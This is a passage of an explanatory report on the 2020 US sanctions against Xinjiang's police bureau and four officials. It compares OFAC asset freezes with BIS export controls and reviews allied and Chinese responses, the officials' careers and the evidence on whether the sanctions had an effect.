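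The Global Magnitsky programme isn't among the 14. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the current text of the relevant section of the EAR, lists the programmes by their tags on OFAC's SDN List and does not include GLOMAG, the Global Magnitsky tag. BIS amended the section in September 2025, but only to change how it treats subsidiaries. In 2024, BIS said it might impose controls under other programmes where those controls would be an effective addition to OFAC's sanctions.

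This omission makes no difference to the XPSB, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. It matters for Chen, Zhu, Wang and Huo, because their sanctions carry no export controls and the 2019 listing did not include them. A German shop could sell Chen an American-made laptop for euros without breaking the asset freeze, as long as no US person took part, and it would not normally need a BIS licence. It would need one if OFAC had designated him under a terrorism programme.

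The gap is trivial for personal purchases, but it would matter more if one of the four owned a business. Suppose Zhu owned a security company in Urumqi. OFAC would treat the company as blocked, but the German dealer could still sell it American-made chips under the ordinary rules for China, which leave many less advanced chips uncontrolled. The sale would need a licence if the XPSB were the end user, whoever placed the order.

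### Subsidiaries and subordinate police bureaus

OFAC and BIS also treat related organisations differently. OFAC's 50 percent rule, a test of half ownership, also counts shares held through other companies and applies even to companies that aren't on the SDN List.

BIS has traditionally asked whether an organisation is legally distinct from the listed one. Restrictions on a listed company also cover its branches in the same country, even if they use another name, but they don't cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS lists it too. Federal Register (2025) records BIS's concern that listed companies could create new companies to buy what they could not buy themselves, and that it had to keep issuing new rules to catch up.

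BIS therefore adopted a 50 percent test of its own, the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which parties on the Entity List held a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 170 more licence applications a year.

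The two tests can produce different results because they count different owners. Suppose the XPSB owned 35 per cent of a software company and the Xinjiang Police College owned 15 per cent. Both are on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would cover the company, along with any other company in which it held half the shares. Of the two owners, Treasury named only the XPSB in July 2020, so OFAC would count only 35 per cent and the company would not be blocked, unless the college was legally part of the XPSB or OFAC had blocked the college separately.

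Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that knew a listed party had a stake in its customer also had to find out how large the stake was. If the seller couldn't, it had to obtain a licence or find an exception that applied. An affiliate could ask BIS to exclude it from its owner's listing.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, following a trade truce between the United States and China. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The older test of legal distinctness therefore applies as of December 2026. The difference probably matters more to Hikvision and the other listed companies, which can easily set up subsidiaries, than to a police force. Even if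 the Affiliates Rule returns in its original form, it will not cover companies owned only by the four men, because the men are not on the Entity List and the Global Magnitsky programme is not among the 14.

The export controls cover the XPSB's subordinate bureaus more clearly than the sanctions do. BIS listed 18 of them by name in 2019, so a German dealer knows that it needs a licence to sell an American-made chip to the Kashgar police. Treasury named none of them when it sanctioned the XPSB. The asset freeze covers the Kashgar bureau if it is legally a branch of the XPSB, but does not automatically apply if it is a separate agency that takes orders from the XPSB, because OFAC's regulations do not block a government agency solely because a blocked party controls it. An American company could not safely rely on that distinction, since money or services for the Kashgar police might still benefit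 the XPSB.

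## What happened after the sanctions?

On 13 July 2020, four days after the US sanctions, China retaliated by announcing sanctions on Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz, Representative Chris Smith, US ambassador-at-large for religious freedom Sam Brownback, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government panel that monitors human rights there. According to Radio Free Asia's *China Levels Retaliatory Sanctions on US Officials Over Xinjiang Measures*, the foreign ministry did not explain what the sanctions restricted. Elegant (2020), in *Why China’s new sanctions single out Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio*, cited an ABC News report of a travel ban.

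China had promised "reciprocal measures", but it sanctioned critics of its policies rather than officials it accused of abuse. Rubio had sponsored the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act in 2019, and Cruz and Smith had backed bills on Hong Kong and other subjects that angered Beijing. Cruz said he had no plans to visit China, but Smith told Radio Free Asia that a visa ban would affect him because he had been hoping to travel to Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

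### Rubio's visit to Beijing

China sanctioned Rubio a second time in August 2020, over Hong Kong. The sanctions became awkward in January 2025, when he took office as Secretary of State. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman gave an ambiguous answer that month when asked whether the foreign minister would speak to him by phone, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing opaque on its travel ban against Rubio* (2025).

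Shortly before Rubio took office, the Chinese government and official media began writing the first syllable of his surname with a different character. Two diplomats told AFP they believed the change let China avoid enforcing its own sanctions, because the entry ban applied to the old spelling, according to The Standard's *Rubio with new Chinese name heads to Beijing despite sanctions*. In March 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave another explanation, saying the sanctions were aimed at Rubio's "words and deeds" as a senator. Reuters' *China suggests sanctions on Rubio no longer in effect* (2026) reported this as a hint that the sanctions had ended.

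Rubio went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. A photograph in Geo News' *Here's how Marco Rubio avoids Chinese sanctions to reach Beijing* (2026) shows him with Trump and Xi Jinping in the Great Hall of the People on 14 May. Alyssa Chen's *Trump visit sees Marco Rubio become first sanctioned US secretary of state* (2026) reports that he was the first serving Secretary of State to visit while under Chinese sanctions, and that Beijing had not explicitly said whether it would waive them.

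China has stopped enforcing the ban against Rubio without formally lifting it. It has explained why it imposed the sanctions, but not when or how they ended. If they apply only to what a person does in Congress, they should still apply to Cruz, who remains a senator. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Strategic Ambiguity* concludes that Beijing keeps its sanctions vague so it can decide case by case whether to enforce them. The US sanctions allow less discretion. Huo had already left the police when OFAC designated him, and a bank in New York would have to block his money regardless of how it spelled his name.

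### Later sanctions by the United States and its allies

On 31 July 2020 OFAC blocked the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state paramilitary organisation that runs farms, factories and several cities. It also blocked Sun Jinlong, the XPCC's former party secretary, and Peng Jiarui, its commander. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the sanctions also covered the many companies the XPCC owns, some of them in the cotton trade. OFAC gave businesses a temporary licence to wind down their dealings with these subsidiaries. The XPCC sanctions probably disrupted foreign companies more than those on the XPSB, which has few foreign customers.

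On 22 March 2021, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada each sanctioned Zhu and Wang Mingshan. They also sanctioned Wang Junzheng, the XPCC's party secretary, and Chen Mingguo, who had recently taken over the XPSB. OFAC added Wang Junzheng and Chen to its own list the same day. The three allies also listed the XPCC's own public security bureau, which is separate from the XPSB.

| July 2020 target | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada |
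|---|---|---|---|
| XPSB | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Chen Quanguo | Left out | Left out | Listed in December 2024 |
| Zhu Hailun | Listed in March 2021 | Listed in March 2021 | Listed in March 2021 |
| Wang Mingshan | Listed in March 2021 | Listed in March 2021 | Listed in March 2021 |
| Huo Liujun | Left out | Left out | Left out in March 2021 |

All three allies sanctioned the bureau's current and previous directors but not the bureau itself. They also left out Chen, the most senior of the American targets, presumably because sanctioning a serving Politburo member would have provoked China more. If so, the restraint gained them little, because China sanctioned ten Europeans and four European organisations on the same day. The European Parliament responded by freezing its approval of an investment agreement with China. In 2025 China lifted the sanctions on members of the Parliament,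 so it can end such measures openly.

On 10 December 2021 OFAC imposed blocking sanctions on Shohrat Zakir, who had recently stepped down as Xinjiang's governor, and Erken Tuniyaz, the acting governor. The same day, Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, which had been added to the Entity List in 2019. Treasury said a SenseTime subsidiary had developed facial recognition software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. Six days later it imposed the same investment ban on eight more companies, including Megvii and Yitu.

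Treasury could have cited the kind of equipment these companies made in a material-support case under Executive Order 13818, but it chose a weaker measure, an investment ban. The ban stopped Americans from buying SenseTime's shares, but it did not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from buying its software.

In December 2024, Canada sanctioned eight more current and former Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet and against followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The eight included Chen, who had left Xinjiang three years earlier.

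### The four men's careers

In January 2021, six months after the US sanctions, Wang was promoted to head of Xinjiang's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the post from which Zhu had overseen the camps. Chen Mingguo succeeded him at the XPSB. Zhu left the leadership of the regional legislature in February 2021, according to the EU's sanctions listing. Huo has had no prominent public role since the sanctions.

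Chen Quanguo stayed in charge of Xinjiang until 25 December 2021, when Ma Xingrui, the governor of Guangdong province, replaced him. In 2022 he took a lower-profile post in rural policy, and that October he lost his seat on the Politburo. He was 66, and Politburo members customarily retire at 68.

There is little evidence that the party promoted Wang in defiance of the sanctions, or that the sanctions eventually led to Chen's departure. Wang moved up to a post that supervises the police, an ordinary step for a regional police chief, and the party may have planned the move before July 2020. Chen had held the Xinjiang post for more than five years, and the party was reshuffling provincial leaders before its 2022 congress. Several other politicians below the customary retirement age left the Politburo at that congress, including Premier Li Keqiang, whom the United States had not sanctioned.

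The party does not publish its reasons for such decisions. Attributing either move to the sanctions would require knowing what would have happened to that official without them. Four careers are too few for a useful comparison with unsanctioned officials, especially since the United States chose these men for their seniority and their role in the crackdown.

### American technology in Xinjiang after 2019

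Some American equipment still reached the Xinjiang police after BIS restricted exports to them. In June 2021 the *New York Times* reported, based on contracts and procurement documents, that Chinese companies were reselling DNA equipment made by the American manufacturers Thermo Fisher and Promega to the police. Thermo Fisher had announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling such equipment in Xinjiang, eight months before the Entity List required it to. But a manufacturer may not know where a distributor in another Chinese province sends its machines.

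The Associated Press published a much broader investigation in September 2025. Its reporters used leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, government and corporate documents, and procurement records. They found that American companies had supplied much of the technology behind China's police surveillance over more than two decades. As late as 2022, for example, Dell and VMware sold storage devices and cloud software to police in Xinjiang and Tibet and to organisations there that supplied data to police. The American companies named generally said they had followed export laws.

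Whether a sale in 2022 was illegal depends on who bought the equipment, who sold it and what the seller knew. An American company needed licences to supply the XPSB, but an organisation that merely passes data to the police may be on neither list.

The Associated Press reported that the flow of American technology slowed considerably starting in 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. This is some of the better evidence that outside pressure had a practical effect. It doesn't show what effect the July 2020 asset freeze had on its own, though, because the slowdown began earlier, and the Entity List, bad publicity and China's own effort to replace foreign suppliers were also reducing the flow.

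Later controls also cannot undo what the police had already learned from American products. The investigation traced some of Xinjiang's policing software to Landasoft, a Chinese company that once resold IBM's i2, a program for finding links between people, places and events. Police with a domestic substitute no longer depend on export licences.

### Are the sanctions only symbolic?

In July 2020 Elegant reported a common view that both countries' sanctions were largely symbolic, because the officials probably had little money in the other country and few plans to travel there. No frozen property belonging to the five has come to light since. The detentions continued for years under the sanctioned officials, and the party promoted one of them.

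Research on other sanctions gives little reason to expect a change in conduct. In the largest study of the question, a team led by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho divided 23 UN sanctions programmes into 63 episodes and judged each against three aims. The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes. They constrained what the target could do in a little over a quarter of episodes, and succeeded in signalling a norm about as often.

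These figures are based on expert judgment, without a control group of similar targets that were not sanctioned. They probably also overstate what the United States could achieve alone in Xinjiang, because UN sanctions bind every country, whereas China has no duty to enforce an American asset freeze and can easily protect its own officials.

Evidence on the Global Magnitsky programme consists mostly of case studies, in which sanctions are one of many pressures. A stronger study would compare sanctioned officials with similar officials whom the United States considered but did not sanction, but the government doesn't publish the names of the second group. In Xinjiang, even if all the camps' trainees had graduated by December 2019, as the governor announced, the sanctions could not have caused this, because they came seven months later.

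Massaro (2026) argues in *Corruption Sanctions Have Their Flaws. Impose Them Anyway* that sanctions on corrupt officials may not break their networks or change their behaviour, but that they protect the US financial system and help reformers. This argument only partly applies to human rights sanctions. Keeping Chen's money out of American banks has some value even if he never tries to use them, but Xinjiang has few reformers who could safely make use of his designation.

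Stigma is harder to measure. The United States had never before sanctioned a serving Politburo member, and China retaliated within four days, which shows that the designation angered the Chinese government. But this isn't evidence that it embarrassed Chen among his colleagues, who may even have thought better of him because of American hostility.

There is better evidence that an SDN listing can deter business partners, including in China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs describes two cases. In the first, OFAC listed a Chinese marine engineering company, and a foreign company then withheld an instalment it owed that company. The Chinese company sued, a Nanjing court froze one of the foreign company's ships, and the foreign company eventually paid a $13.8 million guarantee with OFAC's approval. In the second, China's commerce ministry ordered companies in May 2026 not to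 comply with US sanctions on five Chinese businesses over Iranian oil, but China's financial regulator reportedly asked banks to suspend new loans to one of them, the Hengli refinery in Dalian.

If Chinese regulators steer their own banks away from a sanctioned refinery, the threat of sanctions is real. But a police bureau needs foreign partners and access to dollars far less than an oil refinery or an engineering company does. The threat therefore matters mainly to suppliers with customers abroad, and even they may have been reassured when OFAC chose an investment ban for SenseTime.

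The order of events fits the claim that the US designations opened the way for allies. The EU, the UK and Canada all imposed sanctions within nine months, and two of the four individuals they targeted were already on the American list. But Britain had created its human rights sanctions programme three days before the US designations, and the EU had been developing its own programme since 2019, so they might have used these programmes over Xinjiang anyway. The US may have influenced when its allies acted and whom they named, but it did not persuade them to sanction the XPSB.

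### The position in December 2026

All five targets still appear to be on the SDN List. No removal has been reported, and OFAC could hardly have dropped a former Politburo member unnoticed, especially around Trump's visit to Beijing. OFAC has been clearing out old entries and announced another batch on 7 December. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions* gives a total of more than 1,100 listings removed or updated. Many changes are minor. For instance, OFAC's *Designations Updates; Designations Removals* (2026) revises the addresses and personal details of a Colombian man listed under a drug trafficking programme. The XPSB is an unlikely candidate for this kind of clean-up because it is a working police force and was listed fairly recently.

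The asset freeze also depends on the national emergency that Trump declared in Executive Order 13818. The emergency ends automatically on each anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it within the 90 days before that date, according to the White House's *Message to the Congress on the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2024). Trump signed such a notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Serious Human Rights Abuse* (2025), on 10 December 2025, extending the emergency for one year beyond 20 December.

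He appears to have renewed the emergency again. A Federal Register page of 3 December 2026 pointed to a new continuation notice, according to a news item listed beside EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year*. The page did not show the notice's text. If the notice follows the usual form, the emergency will last until 20 December 2027.

Trump let other emergencies expire in 2026, so renewal is not automatic. The emergency he had declared over Hong Kong on 14 July 2020, the day after China sanctioned Rubio and the others, lapsed in July 2026. He had used it to freeze the assets of Hong Kong and mainland officials. The emergency over the war in Ethiopia ended that September, and OFAC's *Expiration of Emergency With Respect to the Situation in Ethiopia* (2026) announced the removal of the related names at the same time. If the human rights emergency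 had ended, the freeze on the XPSB and the four men would also have lost its current legal basis. The 2016 Global Magnitsky Act allows a president to block property without declaring an emergency, but the government would have had to make the designations again under the act's narrower terms.

The Hong Kong emergency concerned only China, so Trump could end it as a gesture to Beijing or let it lapse. The human rights emergency supports sanctions on people all over the world, and ending it to please China would have lifted the sanctions on hundreds of others. The difference in how he treated Hong Kong and Xinjiang therefore doesn't necessarily mean that he cares more about the Uyghurs than about people in Hong Kong.

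Trade measures are a clearer sign that Xinjiang remains in dispute despite improved relations between the two governments. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, US customs presumes that goods from Xinjiang, or from companies on a government list, involve forced labour, and bars them unless the importer proves otherwise. The Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese organisations to the list on 31 July 2026, eleven weeks after the Beijing summit, according to China Radio International's *China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the additions economic coercion and said there was no forced labour in Xinjiang. China Radio International's *China lehnt Aufnahme chinesischer Unternehmen in US-Sanktionsliste ab* (2026) reports that the department added another three on 28 October, and that the ministry again promised to defend China's interests with the "necessary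 measures".
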